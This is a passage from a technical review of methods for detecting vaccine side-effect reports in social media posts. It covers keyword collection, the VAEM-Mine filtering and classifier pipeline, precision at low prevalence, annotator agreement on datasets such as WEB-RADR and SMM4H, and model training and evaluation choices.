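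The final list contained "vaccine", "vaccination" and "vaccinated", spellings such as "vax", "vaxine" and "vacinated", and "flu shot" with or without the space. It included no symptoms, so it could find a post about an unexpected illness as easily as one about a sore arm. But it would miss posts that used none of the listed terms, such as "that jab has wrecked my arm" or "second dose yesterday, can't get out of bed".

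Another study of flu vaccine tweets, *Examining the Negative Sentiments Related to Influenza Vaccination from 2017 to 2022*, made nearly the opposite choice. It kept tweets containing "flu jab", "flu vaccine", "influenza jab" or "influenza vaccine", but its list did not include "flu shot". Since "jab" is mainly British and "shot" mainly American, the two lists would favour different countries.

Brand names help find posts about COVID-19 vaccines. In *Using a Machine Learning Approach to Monitor COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events*, Lian, Du and Tang (2022) searched for names such as Pfizer and Moderna as well as "vaccine". They then used hand-written rules to pick out personal experiences, which left 111,229 tweets, and labelled a random 5,600 of them. This sample can show how many irrelevant tweets got past the rules, but not how many real experiences the rules removed.

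It is unclear whether longer keyword lists are worth the extra work. *Methods for Social Media Monitoring Related to Vaccination* (Karafillakis, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 studies, most of them about attitudes to vaccines. Searches with one to three keywords were the most common, and only 10 studies used more extensive searches. The review found no data comparing the accuracy of short and long lists.

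### What platforms and suppliers leave out

In 35 of those 86 studies, researchers typed their searches into a website by hand. This is slow, and the results can depend on the searcher's location and browsing history. Most of the other studies used an application programming interface (API), through which a program requests posts directly from the platform, or a monitoring tool built on an API.

An API may supply only a sample of posts. Karafillakis and colleagues put Twitter's sample at roughly 1% of public tweets. If a serious side effect appeared in four public tweets, a random 1% sample would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. A sample that small can still show how often people mention common side effects such as sore arms, but it is nearly useless for finding rare ones.

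Commercial suppliers sell broader access, but buyers may not know exactly what it includes. *Application of a Language Model Tool for COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Event Monitoring* (Daluwatte, Khromava and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the vaccine manufacturer Sanofi built on a feed from the company Synthesio. The feed covered 190 countries and 61 languages, but Synthesio does not disclose which platforms and websites it searches. For tweets, Synthesio supplied only identification numbers, so Sanofi had to request the text from Twitter, which normally can't return tweets that have since been deleted.

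Sanofi's team also dropped non-English sentences typed in the standard English alphabet, because translation software handles them badly. That could exclude many people who type Hindi or Arabic this way. To protect privacy, the system kept only the counts, so nobody can go back to the original posts to look for side effects it missed.

### From 811,010 tweets to 9,991 mentions

The best-documented attempt to find vaccine side-effect posts is VAEM-Mine (VAEM stands for "vaccine adverse event mention"), which grew out of the Monash thesis. In *Vaccine Adverse Event Mining of Twitter Conversations*, Khademi Habibabadi, Delir Haghighi and colleagues (2022) started with 811,010 tweets and ended with 9,991 that people had labelled as mentions.

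| Stage | Tweets left | The 9,991 mentions as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 811,010 | 1.23% |
| After cleaning | 688,357 | 1.45% |
| After the first topic filter | 117,974 | 8.47% |
| After the second topic filter | 98,891 | 10.10% |

Cleaning removed duplicates and tweets of fewer than five words. Removing duplicates gets rid of copied messages, but if two people independently write the same sentence about a sore arm, only one of their tweets remains. The five-word minimum also removes short reports such as "Flu shot wrecked me."

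The main filter was a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they use, with no need for labels. The version that worked best assumes that each tweet has a single topic, which suits short messages. Without guidance, such a program might put side effects in their own group or spread them across several, depending partly on how many groups it has to make.

To choose a topic model, Khademi Habibabadi labelled 1,400 tweets by subject, 222 of them as side-effect mentions, then compared three topic-modelling programs, each set to produce between 2 and 22 topics. The aim was to find the model that gathered the most mentions into a single topic without too many other tweets. The score was a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision, because a later classifier can remove irrelevant tweets but can't recover mentions already discarded. The best-scoring model had 14 topics,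 one of which contained 220 of the 222 mentions and 265 of the other labelled tweets.

The team discarded everything outside that topic. A second topic model then divided the remaining tweets into nine smaller groups. The best group held 76% of the mentions, and more than half of its tweets were mentions. Keeping only that group would have saved a great deal of labelling but lost the other 24% of mentions. The team instead kept three of the nine groups from its first round of data collection and all nine from the second.

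Topic filters don't always separate posts cleanly. In the study that searched for "flu jab", 11.1% of the negative tweets did not fit any of the topic model's five topics. A monitor that discarded such tweets could miss unusual complaints.

Khademi Habibabadi labelled the 98,891 remaining tweets with help from a vaccine expert, and the team then trained a range of classifiers to pick out those that mentioned a side effect. The team left most of the tweets without a mention out of the training data, so that the two kinds were about equally common. Researchers studying other medicines have instead created artificial examples of the rarer kind, though in one such study listed by Guellil and colleagues, the best F1 score was only 0.43.

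The best classifier was RoBERTa Large, a fine-tuned language model, with an F1 score of 0.91.

### A balanced test and a more realistic one

That score combines results from two different test sets. One contained 828 tweets, about half of which were mentions. The other started with 3,014 tweets that appeared to come from the Australian state of Victoria between February and June 2018. The topic filter kept 614 of them, and the team used them all without balancing, so this set is much closer to what a working monitor would receive.

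The table shows how RoBERTa Large did on each. The counts are from the thesis, and the last row is calculated from them. The false-positive rate is the share of tweets without a mention that the classifier flags.

| | Balanced | Victorian | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a mention | 431 | 90 | 521 |
| Tweets without one | 397 | 524 | 921 |
| Mentions found | 409 | 85 | 494 |
| False alarms | 61 | 10 | 71 |
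| Precision | 0.870 | 0.895 | 0.874 |
| Recall | 0.949 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| F1 | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| False-positive rate | 15.4% | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The classifier did equally well on both sets by F1, but it wrongly flagged tweets without a side-effect mention eight times as often in the balanced set. The thesis suggests this happened because the team balanced the set by keeping tweets without a mention that matched the topics of those with one. Many of the kept tweets were therefore about getting a flu shot and how people felt, and these are the hardest to tell apart from real mentions. Having few tweets without a mention made high precision easier to reach in the balanced set, but those tweets were more confusing, and the two effects happened to cancel out.

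They didn't cancel out for every classifier. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word frequencies, scored 0.80 on the balanced set after the first round of training but only 0.61 on the Victorian set. It found 82 of the 90 Victorian mentions but also flagged 99 ordinary tweets, so most of the tweets it flagged were false alarms. A team that tested it only on balanced data could have thought it nearly ready for use.

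### Why precision falls when mentions are rare

The relationship between a classifier's error rates and its precision is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The first term in the denominator represents correctly flagged posts, and the second represents falsely flagged ones. As side-effect mentions become rarer, the number of correctly flagged posts decreases while the number of falsely flagged posts stays almost constant.

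Khademi Habibabadi and colleagues estimated that in the 98,891 filtered tweets their classifier would have a recall of 0.948 and 1,370 false alarms among 88,900 ordinary tweets, a false-positive rate of 1.54%. The paper does not work out what would happen at other prevalences. Putting its two figures into the formula gives these results for 100,000 posts:

| Prevalence | True mentions | Found | False alarms | Precision |
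|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,480 | 1,386 | 0.87 |
| 1.45% | 1,450 | 1,375 | 1,518 | 0.48 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 190 | 1,537 | 0.11 |
| 0.05% | 50 | 47 | 1,539 | 0.03 |

The prevalence in the first row is close to that of the filtered tweets, and the second row matches the cleaned tweets before filtering. The last two rows are roughly the rates at which Sanofi's system detected adverse events, which were about one for every 500 mentions of a COVID-19 vaccine up to the end of 2021 and one for every 2,000 in 2022. These rates include false detections, so the true prevalence may have been different, but they suggest that 10% is far above what a monitor would find in an unfiltered feed.

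This is the main reason to filter first. VAEM-Mine's topic filter raised the prevalence of side-effect posts about sevenfold by removing news headlines, arguments about vaccine policy and other tweets that look nothing like a personal complaint. A classifier run directly on the cleaned tweets would raise about as many false alarms as correct ones if its false-positive rate stayed at 1.54%. That rate might fall, because news headlines may be easier to reject than chat about flu shots, or rise, because the classifier saw few headlines in training. The thesis leaves testing the classifier on unfiltered tweets to future work.

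Low precision also makes it hard to see changes over time. Suppose a monitor receives 100,000 posts a week, of which 200 are true mentions. The classifier flags 1,727 posts, most of them false alarms. If the number of true mentions doubles to 400, it flags 1,913, an increase of only 11%. If vaccine news brought in 11% more posts without any new true mentions, the number of flags would rise by almost as much.

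If 0.2% of posts report side effects, a classifier with the same recall would reach a precision of 0.87 only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 3,500 ordinary posts. Newer language models, such as those reviewed in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, may come closer to that rate, but only a test with thousands of ordinary posts could confirm this.

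### Where the 1.54% comes from

Khademi Habibabadi and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate of 1.54% rather than measuring it. They applied the recall of 0.948 from the combined test set to the 9,991 mentions, which gave 9,472 mentions found. They then worked out that the precision of 0.874 from the same test set would mean 1,370 false alarms.

The recall measured on the combined test set can reasonably carry over to the filtered tweets, because it depends only on how the classifier handles true mentions. Precision also depends on how common mentions are, so it can't carry over: they made up 36% of the combined set but only 10% of the filtered tweets. The false-positive rate might carry over. It was 7.7% in the combined set, five times as high as the paper's calculation implies.

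Recalculating the precision with the rate from each test set, and keeping recall at 0.948, gives very different answers:

| Source of the false-positive rate | Rate | False alarms in 88,900 ordinary tweets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the paper | 1.54% | 1,370 | 0.87 |
| Victorian test set | 1.91% | 1,697 | 0.85 |
| Combined test set | 7.71% | 6,853 | 0.58 |
| Balanced test set | 15.37% | 13,660 | 0.41 |

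The Victorian rate is the most believable of the three measured rates because those tweets went through the filter and nobody then selected the difficult ones. The published precision is therefore probably close to correct, even though the method used to calculate it is wrong.

The Victorian false-alarm rate is still uncertain because it rests on only 10 false alarms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.5%, which puts precision between 0.75 and 0.92. According to the thesis, the team also tuned its models by their F1 scores and made its final judgments on the Victorian set throughout development. A model chosen partly because it did well on those 614 tweets may do somewhat worse on new ones.

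After balancing its dataset, the team had about 78,000 labelled tweets left that it used for neither training nor testing. It could have made a better estimate by running the classifier on these and counting the false alarms, giving extra weight to the confusing tweets because most of them had already gone into the balanced dataset.

### How many mentions were lost

Recall is harder to check than precision. Someone can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged posts, but measuring recall requires finding the mentions the system missed, which are scattered among hundreds of thousands of discarded posts.

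Khademi Habibabadi and colleagues estimated that VAEM-Mine found 8,992 of the 10,090 mentions in the cleaned tweets, or 89%. They based the total on the assumption that the topic filter kept 99% of mentions. They then assumed that the classifier found 90% of the 9,991 mentions that passed the filter, rounding its performance in testing. Using its actual recall of 0.948 would have given 9,472 mentions, or 94% of the total, so the published estimate is cautious on this point.

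The 99% figure comes from random sampling, which few studies of this kind attempt. In the thesis, a sample of 10,000 cleaned tweets contained 128 mentions, 127 of them in the topic that the filter kept. A further 5,000 tweets from the discarded topics contained two more, bringing the total to 3 mentions in 13,309 discarded tweets.

The number of mentions lost can be estimated by scaling up:

missed mentions ≈ discarded posts × (mentions in the sample / posts in the sample)

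Samples of the 570,383 tweets discarded by the first filter contained only three mentions, so the filter probably lost about 129 in total (95% interval about 27 to 376). The second filter lost at least 94 more, which Khademi Habibabadi found by labelling one of the groups it had removed. On these figures, the two filters together kept about 98% of mentions (between 96% and 99%). The classifier also missed some, so the whole system would find about 93%.

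A separate check on the Victorian tweets is consistent with this. Khademi Habibabadi labelled all 3,014 tweets before filtering and found 93 mentions. The filter kept 90 of them (97%).

Sampling discarded posts gives a less precise estimate of recall when mentions are rarer. Suppose a filter finds 180 mentions and discards 85,000 posts, and a sample of 13,309 discarded posts again contains three mentions. The estimate would be 19 missed mentions, but the interval would run from 4 to 56, so recall could be between 76% and 98%. A monitor would have to read far more discarded posts to narrow that range.

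The filter may also have lost a large share of the serious mentions. The typical mention in these tweets was a sore arm after a flu shot, and the filter kept the topic whose language best matched such complaints. A parent's account of a seizure two weeks after a vaccination might read differently. If 20 of 10,000 mentions described events that serious and the filter lost half of them, overall recall would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. Three missed mentions are too few to show whether this happened. A better check would draw an extra sample from discarded posts that contain words such as "hospital" or "seizure", and report recall for serious events separately.

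None of these estimates covers tweets that the search never collected or that cleaning removed. According to the thesis, the search terms probably missed some mentions. Sampling the discarded tweets can't show how many, because the missed posts were never collected. One way to estimate the number would be to add "jab" and a few other rejected terms to the search for a week and check a random sample of the extra posts for mentions.

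## How people label posts, and how far they agree

For VAEM-Mine, one author decided which tweets were true mentions, and a vaccine expert checked those decisions. Every score depends on these labels. Two other people might have labelled some tweets differently, which would have given the same classifier a different score.

### From guideline to final label

Researchers usually start by writing guidelines for what to mark. In *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, which concerns official trial reports, annotators (the people who label) had to ignore events that had not yet happened, mark the whole phrase describing an event, and mark every mention of it.

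Annotators then try the guideline on a small batch, compare their answers and rewrite any unclear rules. *Promoting Reproducible Research for Characterizing Nonmedical Use of Medications Through Data Annotation* describes a team that used 517 tweets for these trial rounds. In later batches, more than one annotator labelled some of the tweets, but annotators didn't know which ones, so they could not take extra care over them.

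Ideally, at least two people label every post without seeing each other's answers. This is expensive, so many teams do less. In *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025), a study of Reddit posts about opioids, two annotators practised on shared posts until they agreed on more than 95%, then divided the rest between them. In *Task as Context Prompting for Accurate Medical Symptom Coding* (2025), each annotator took about a third of 500 vaccine adverse event reports, and a senior annotator checked the results. VAEM-Mine also relied on checking existing labels. Reviewers who can see the first label may accept it when in doubt, so checking is better at catching slips than at revealing differences of opinion.

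When annotators disagree, they can discuss the post until they reach a consensus, take a majority vote or ask an expert to decide. Some teams discard the post instead. *ASAVACT*, a collection of Arabic tweets labelled by opinion on COVID-19 vaccines, lost 31% of its tweets this way. *Analysis of the effect of sentiment analysis on extracting adverse drug reactions* also kept only posts with complete agreement. Discarding disputed posts makes a test easier than real monitoring, where a system has to handle confusing posts too.

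Few studies publish their labelling rules. Guellil and colleagues found comprehensive guidelines in only 12% of the 100 papers they reviewed, and in none of the 15 they list under classification, which include VAEM-Mine. Without the guidelines, it is hard to tell whether two studies defined an adverse event the same way. In WEB-RADR's collection of tweets about medicines, for example, the most common "adverse event" was that the medicine didn't work. A vaccine team similarly has to decide whether catching flu after a flu shot counts as an adverse event.

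### Posts that divide annotators

The invented posts below show five common reasons for disagreement.

| Post | One annotator's reading | Another's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Flu shot at noon and here come the chills" | The chills have started | The writer is worried about getting them |
| "Boosted Thursday, shivering since Friday, positive covid test Saturday" | A health problem after a vaccination | An infection that has nothing to do with the vaccine |
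| "Half my office was off sick after the jab" | Illness in people the writer knows | A rumour about nobody in particular |
| "My arm has officially resigned since that vaccine" | A sore arm, described with a joke | A joke with no real symptom |
| "Arm so sore I couldn't lift the kettle" | The event is "sore" | The event is the whole sentence |

A guideline can settle some of these cases. For example, the shivering counts as an adverse event even if the infection is the more likely explanation. But whatever the guideline, annotators have to guess whether the writer meant that the chills had started.

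Jokes can be easy to misread. Khademi Habibabadi and colleagues give the example of a tweet that blames childhood vaccines for grey hair, baldness and weight gain, then ends, "Because of vaccines I've started aging instead of dying as a baby." They correctly labelled it as containing no mention of an adverse event, but an annotator who read only the beginning could have recorded three.

### Cohen's kappa

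The simplest measure of agreement is the share of posts that two annotators label the same way. Suppose they label 1,000 posts, each marks 100 as mentions, and they have 60 of these in common:

| | Second annotator: mention | Second annotator: no mention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: mention | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| First annotator: no mention | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

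The two labelers agree on 920 of 1,000 posts, so raw agreement is 0.92. But two people who each marked 100 posts at random would also agree on most of the 1,000. The probability that both would mark a given post is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that both would leave it unmarked is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

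κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the scale that *ASAVACT* uses, 0.56 is "moderate" and anything above 0.81 is "almost perfect", though these labels are only conventions.

When mentions are rare, raw agreement overstates how consistently annotators identify them, because most of it comes from posts that obviously contain none. If each annotator marked 10 of the 1,000 posts, with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the posts, but kappa would be slightly below zero. If each marked 500 posts and raw agreement was again 0.92, kappa would be 0.84.

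Researchers can also treat one annotator's labels as the reference and calculate the other's F1 score. In the example, precision and recall are both 60/100, so F1 is 0.60. This calculation leaves out the 860 posts that neither annotator marked.

F1 is especially useful for extraction, where annotators mark phrases within posts. Kappa requires a count of the phrases that both annotators left unmarked, but there is no natural way to count them because any run of words could be a phrase. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) confirms that researchers commonly use kappa for classification and F1 for extraction.

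Agreement on phrases also depends on how closely annotators' choices must match. *Automatically Recognizing Medication and Adverse Event Information*, a study of official reports on medicines, found a kappa of only 0.34 for phrases that stated a duration when annotators had to choose exactly the same words. The study that discarded disputed posts found a kappa of 0.81 on Twitter and 0.85 on a patient forum, but it accepted approximate matches.

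People may also agree on the event but not on how it relates to the medicine. In *Generalizability of machine learning methods in detecting adverse drug events*, which used clinical notes, the F1 score between annotators was 0.95 for marking adverse events and 0.71 for linking them to a drug. People labeling vaccine posts could have the same difficulty when someone got flu and COVID-19 shots on the same day.

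In *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.75 for a collection of 6,435 Reddit posts about drug use. A toxicologist labelled drugs, doses and effects throughout the collection, and two medical science students independently labelled the part used for testing. The 0.75 is a single figure for all three kinds of label, so agreement on effects alone could have been lower.

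### The SMM4H tweets

Many systems train on tweets from Social Media Mining for Health (SMM4H), a series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same posts. *Overview of the Fifth Social Media Mining for Health Applications* (Klein, Alimova and colleagues, 2020) describes that year's English collection, which had 25,678 training tweets about medicines, 2,377 of which reported an adverse effect, and 4,759 test tweets, 194 of which reported one.

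*An Assessment of Mentions of Adverse Drug Events on Social Media* (Yu and Vydiswaran, 2022) reports that two annotators labelled the English tweets independently, with a kappa of 0.82, and then resolved their disagreements. Agreement was lower for the French tweets, on which two pairs of annotators reached 0.61 and 0.69, and for the Russian tweets, at 0.49. For the Russian figure, the organisers combined three crowd workers' answers into one label for each tweet and compared it with another annotator's.

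### The WEB-RADR tweets

The WEB-RADR reference set took a lot of work to build and may still contain many mistakes. Dietrich, Gattepaille and colleagues (2020), in *Adverse Events in Twitter-Development of a Benchmark Reference Dataset*, sampled 57,473 tweets that matched search terms for six medicines, including the sleeping pill zolpidem and the epilepsy medicine levetiracetam. Two teams of nine drug safety specialists worked separately for about ten months. They judged each tweet without looking at the writer's other tweets, and counted an adverse event only if the tweet presented it as a personal experience.

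The work took longer than planned, so both teams labelled only 33,162 of the tweets. They agreed that 507 contained an adverse event and that 31,340 did not, and they disagreed about 1,315. Raw agreement was 96%, but these counts imply a kappa of about 0.42, which Dietrich and colleagues don't report. The F1 score between the teams was 0.44. Only 28% of the 1,822 tweets flagged by at least one team were flagged by both.

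Some of these disagreements arose from problems unrelated to symptoms, such as identifying the medicine. "Freederm", for instance, is a brand name for two different products. Staff turnover was also high, so newcomers kept joining annotators who had months of practice. Other tweets were unclear about whose experience they described. In one that said a medicine "makes you hungry", "you" could mean the writer or people in general.

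Experienced coders then reviewed the 507 tweets that both teams had labelled as mentions, all the tweets the teams disagreed on, and 1,037 that both had rejected but an automatic classifier had flagged as likely mentions. The coders accepted 991 tweets as mentions. One or both teams had rejected at least 484 of these, so a single team's labels would have produced a very different reference set.

Two further checks brought the total to 1,056 mentions, or 1.8% of the collection. In the first, new reviewers found adverse events in 8 of 300 randomly chosen tweets labelled as having none. At that rate, about 860 mentions would have been missed in the roughly 32,000 such tweets that people had read (95% interval roughly 370 to 1,670). In the second, reviewers reread 1,200 rejected tweets, starting with the ones the classifier rated most likely to be mentions. They found 58 more, but only one was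 in the last hundred tweets, which suggests that fewer than 860 were missed. Even so, a few hundred mentions are probably still labelled as negatives in the reference set.

The collection has also shrunk. Twitter's rules allowed Dietrich and colleagues to publish only the tweets' IDs and labels. By 2022, Yu and Vydiswaran could retrieve the text of only 34,369 tweets, including 645 of the 1,056 mentions. Researchers who download the collection at different times may therefore be testing on different posts.

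### Annotators' politics

Vaccination is a divisive political issue in the United States, so people with different politics might label the same post differently. Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, using 2,000 YouTube comments chosen to include many by people who regretted a COVID-19 vaccination. They recruited 201 American annotators, and one Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labelled each comment. The annotators decided whose experience the comment described, whether that person was vaccinated and whether the comment expressed regret. A majority vote settled each label.

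The table shows the kappas. The first column uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

| Question | All three | Democrat and Republican | Democrat and Independent | Republican and Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose experience? | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Vaccinated? | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Regret? | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Democrats and Republicans were not the pair of groups that agreed least on any of the three questions, which suggests that party loyalty didn't cause most of the disagreement. But each comment had only one annotator from each group, so the study can't show how well two Democrats or two Republicans would agree, which is needed to separate the effect of politics from ordinary differences between people. Haste may also have lowered agreement, since the median annotator spent about 19 minutes on 30 comments, or less than 40 seconds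 on each.

In a separate test, political affiliation significantly affected answers about whose experience a comment described, but not answers about vaccination or regret. This matters for vaccine safety because only posts about the writer or someone they know count as mentions, not general claims. A team of annotators with similar politics might systematically count more or fewer second-hand stories than another team. For regret, the groups could have marked similar numbers of comments but chosen different ones, as the low kappas suggest.

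Annotators' politics may affect labels for common symptoms less than labels for regret, because a sore arm is probably less open to interpretation. Politics could have more effect on labels for deaths or infertility, which are common subjects of political arguments about vaccines. To find out, researchers would need several annotators from each political group to label the same side-effect posts.

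### Labels made by language models

Large language models can label posts much faster than people, so researchers could use them to create reference labels, but recent results suggest caution with the models tested so far. Stanley and colleagues tested eight models on their comments without further training. The best F1 scores were 0.81 for regret and 0.75 for whose experience the comment described. They then built a system around a fine-tuned model, which answered all three questions correctly for 62% of the 400 test comments. Some of its apparent mistakes may have been reasonable answers to comments on which people also disagreed.

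In the Reddit collection on drug use, GPT-4 found 41% of the effects that people had marked. Wang and colleagues warn that labels based on a language model's judgement may be unreliable when posts contain slang. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and would probably miss fewer effects.

Labelling test data with a more capable model would still be risky, because the model being tested may make the same mistakes. Suppose a collection has 100 true mentions of side effects, and the labelling model misses 20 of them because they are in slang. A tested model that missed the same 20 but found the other 80 would have a measured recall of 1.0, although its true recall was 0.8.

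The WEB-RADR collection contains labels that no person checked. To save time, Dietrich and colleagues automatically labelled 24,311 tweets as negative because an older kind of classifier had given them low scores. People had already read 5,987 tweets with such low scores, and only 5 contained an adverse event. At that rate, the shortcut would miss only about 20 mentions, but the known misses mostly involved rarely reported problems, such as damage to the heart.

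Using models to help annotators is safer than using them to replace annotators. Stanley and colleagues used a model to find comments likely to express regret, then had people label them. Reviewers could also recheck posts where a model disagrees with a human label. A test set would still need some randomly chosen posts that people labelled without seeing the model's answers.

### What disagreement means for a model's score

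A model can score higher against the final labels than the annotators score against each other. In the example with 1,000 posts, the F1 score between the two annotators was 0.60. Suppose they discuss the 80 disputed posts and accept 40 as mentions, 20 from each annotator. The final list then has 100 mentions, and each annotator originally found 80 of them and marked 20 other posts. Each would score 0.80 against the final labels, and so would a model only as good as either of them. If they disagreed because they were tired or careless, a model could score even higher, since the discussion would have corrected those mistakes.

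Real ambiguity limits the score. If the final label on each of the 80 disputed posts was random, nobody could predict which 40 would count as mentions. The best strategy would be to flag all 80 along with the 60 clear mentions, which would give a recall of 1.0, a precision of 100/140 and an F1 of 0.83.

Wrong labels also lower the score of a good system. If 300 true mentions remain among the WEB-RADR negatives, a perfect system would flag 1,356 tweets, but only 1,056 would count as correct. Its F1 score would be 0.88.

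How close models come to such limits varies widely. If two annotators mark the same share of posts, p, kappa converts to an F1 score:

F1 = κ × (1 − p) + p

The table applies this to the 2020 SMM4H tweets, treating the French agreement figures as kappas.

| Language | Agreement | Equivalent F1 | Best system's F1 | Mentions in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 2,377 |
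| Russian | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 666 |
| French | 0.61–0.69 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.17 | 39 |

The best English system scored well below the annotators' agreement with each other, so disputed labels alone can't explain its errors. The best French system did far worse even though the annotators agreed fairly well, probably because it had few examples to learn from. The French test set contained only 10 mentions, so the system's score is very uncertain.

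Scores on a more recent vaccine test are much higher. Nwesri, Elbaabaa and Shinbir (2025), in *Enhancing Vaccine Reaction Detection from Social Media Using Optimized Transformer Fine-Tuning*, report on an SMM4H competition to find personal reactions to shingles vaccines on Reddit. The teams' average F1 score was 0.938, and the organisers' own system scored 0.946. Many of the remaining errors could be on posts that people would also disagree about, or they could come from weaknesses the teams' models share. It is hard to tell which, because Nwesri and colleagues don't report how well the annotators agreed.

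Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If neither of them knows a slang word for fainting, both will miss every post that uses it. A model that recognises the word will then have its correct detections counted as false positives, which lowers its measured precision.

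## How models detect side effects, and how well they score

A classifier should flag a post like this invented one: "2nd dose of Moderna yesterday. First dose was nothing but today my poor arm is dead." An extraction program should mark "Moderna", "2nd dose", "First dose" and "arm is dead". A further task, linking, joins "arm is dead" to the second dose, even though "First dose" is closer to it in the text.

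Researchers usually test these tasks separately, so a high score on one doesn't mean a system can turn a post into a correct record.

### Labelling each word

Most extraction programs give every word a label. In a common scheme, B marks the first word of a phrase, I marks a later word inside it, and O marks a word outside any phrase:

| my | poor | arm | is | dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | B-event | I-event | I-event |

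The B label separates adjacent symptoms. The program in *Monitoring User Opinions and Side Effects on COVID-19 Vaccines in the Twittersphere* only distinguished words inside a symptom from words outside one, so it would treat "sore arm headache" as a single symptom.

The right label for a word depends on the words around it. "Dead" belongs to a symptom in "my arm is dead" but not in "my phone is dead". A conditional random field, an older statistical method, handles this by choosing the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text. It can learn, for example, that an I label should never come directly after an O label.

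Lian, Du and Tang used this method in *Using a Machine Learning Approach to Monitor COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events*, which shows roughly what was possible before large language models. Of their 5,600 labelled tweets, 3,384 (60%) contained a personal account of a side effect. Their best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees. It had a precision of 0.906, a recall of 0.946 and an F1 score of 0.926. Extraction was harder, with F1 scores of 0.851 for vaccine names, 0.857 for doses and 0.770 for adverse events. People can describe an adverse event such as a sore arm in many ways, whereas there are only a few vaccine names.

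When an extractor reads only the tweets that a classifier passes on, it misses any adverse events in the tweets the classifier rejects. The classifier found 94.6% of the personal accounts, and the extractor found 75.5% of the adverse events in the tweets it read. If the extractor does equally well on the tweets the classifier passes on, the two together find about 71% of adverse events.

The tweets were also easier for models to handle than those in an ordinary feed. The collection included only tweets that contained the word "vaccine", a word such as "my" or "me", and at least one of 111 listed symptoms or a variation of it. The invented post about Moderna would have been left out because it never uses the word "vaccine".

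### Strict and relaxed matching

If an annotator has marked "arm is dead" in "my poor arm is dead", strict matching requires a model to mark exactly the same words. Relaxed matching usually accepts any overlap, though definitions vary.

| Words the model marks | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| arm is dead | Correct | Correct |
| my poor arm is dead | Wrong | Correct |
| dead | Wrong | Correct |
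| my poor | Wrong | Wrong |

Strict matching counts a partial match as two errors, a false positive for the words the model marked and a false negative for the phrase the annotator marked. If a model and an annotator mark the same ten phrases, except that the model includes an extra word in two of them, the model's strict F1 is 0.80 and its relaxed F1 is 1.0.

Neither rule fully meets a safety officer's needs. Strict matching marks down "my poor arm is dead" for its extra words, although they would not change the medical term. Relaxed matching accepts "dead" on its own, which the coding step could turn into a report of a death. The choice of rule can easily change a score by 0.1. For instance, in *AE-GPT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the same model scored 0.704 with strict matching and 0.816 with relaxed matching in tests on official reports.

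### Fine-tuning, and the shingles competition

The largest recent test on vaccine posts was the 2025 SMM4H competition on reactions to shingles vaccines. Teams received 2,521 training posts, 46% of which mentioned a reaction, and 786 validation posts for checking their progress. They then ran their systems on 8,113 test posts with hidden labels.

Nwesri and colleagues describe their entry in enough detail to show how fine-tuning works:

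1. They started with a version of RoBERTa-Large that other researchers had trained on 154 million tweets, so it had already learned a lot about informal English.
2. Software split each post into tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept at most 128 of them. In a long Reddit post, the model would never see a symptom that came after the cut.
3. The model read a training post and gave a probability that it described a reaction.
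4. The training program compared this answer with the human label and adjusted the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It changed only the last two layers and the part that summarises the post, leaving the rest as it was.
5. After each pass through the training posts, the team checked the model on the validation posts. Training stopped when the results no longer improved.

The size of the adjustments in step 4 mattered a lot. The model scored 0.910 in the team's first official run. For the second, the team made the adjustments a hundred times smaller, built them up gradually at the start, and raised the number of passes from 10 to 16. The score rose to 0.945. Precision stayed at 0.916 while recall rose from 0.904 to 0.976, so the model found most of the reactions it had been missing without a higher proportion of false alarms.

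The difference in score between the team's two runs was larger than the difference between its two large models, so a comparison of models may partly measure how carefully each one was trained. BERT-Large, which had no special training on tweets, scored 0.923 on the test posts. A smaller RoBERTa model scored only 0.850, even though it had been trained on tweets.

The median team scored 0.944, and the organisers' own system scored 0.946. Caron (2025) reports a score of 0.951 in *Multilingual and Monolingual Adverse Event Classification using Transformers*, which beat the average and the median but may not have been the winning entry. In the same competition, Caron's system for finding side effects of medicines in four languages scored 0.633.

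The top scores differ very little. If all 8,113 test posts counted towards the score and 46% of them described a reaction, chance alone could move a score of 0.95 up or down by about 0.005, which is nearly as large as the gap between the median team and Caron.

### Prompting

In zero-shot prompting, the researcher gives the model the post and an instruction, such as "Does the writer describe a health problem after their own vaccination?" In few-shot prompting, the prompt also contains a few posts with the right answers. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to work out whether the writer got the vaccine, whether a symptom followed, and whose symptom it was before it answers. None of these methods requires further training of the model.

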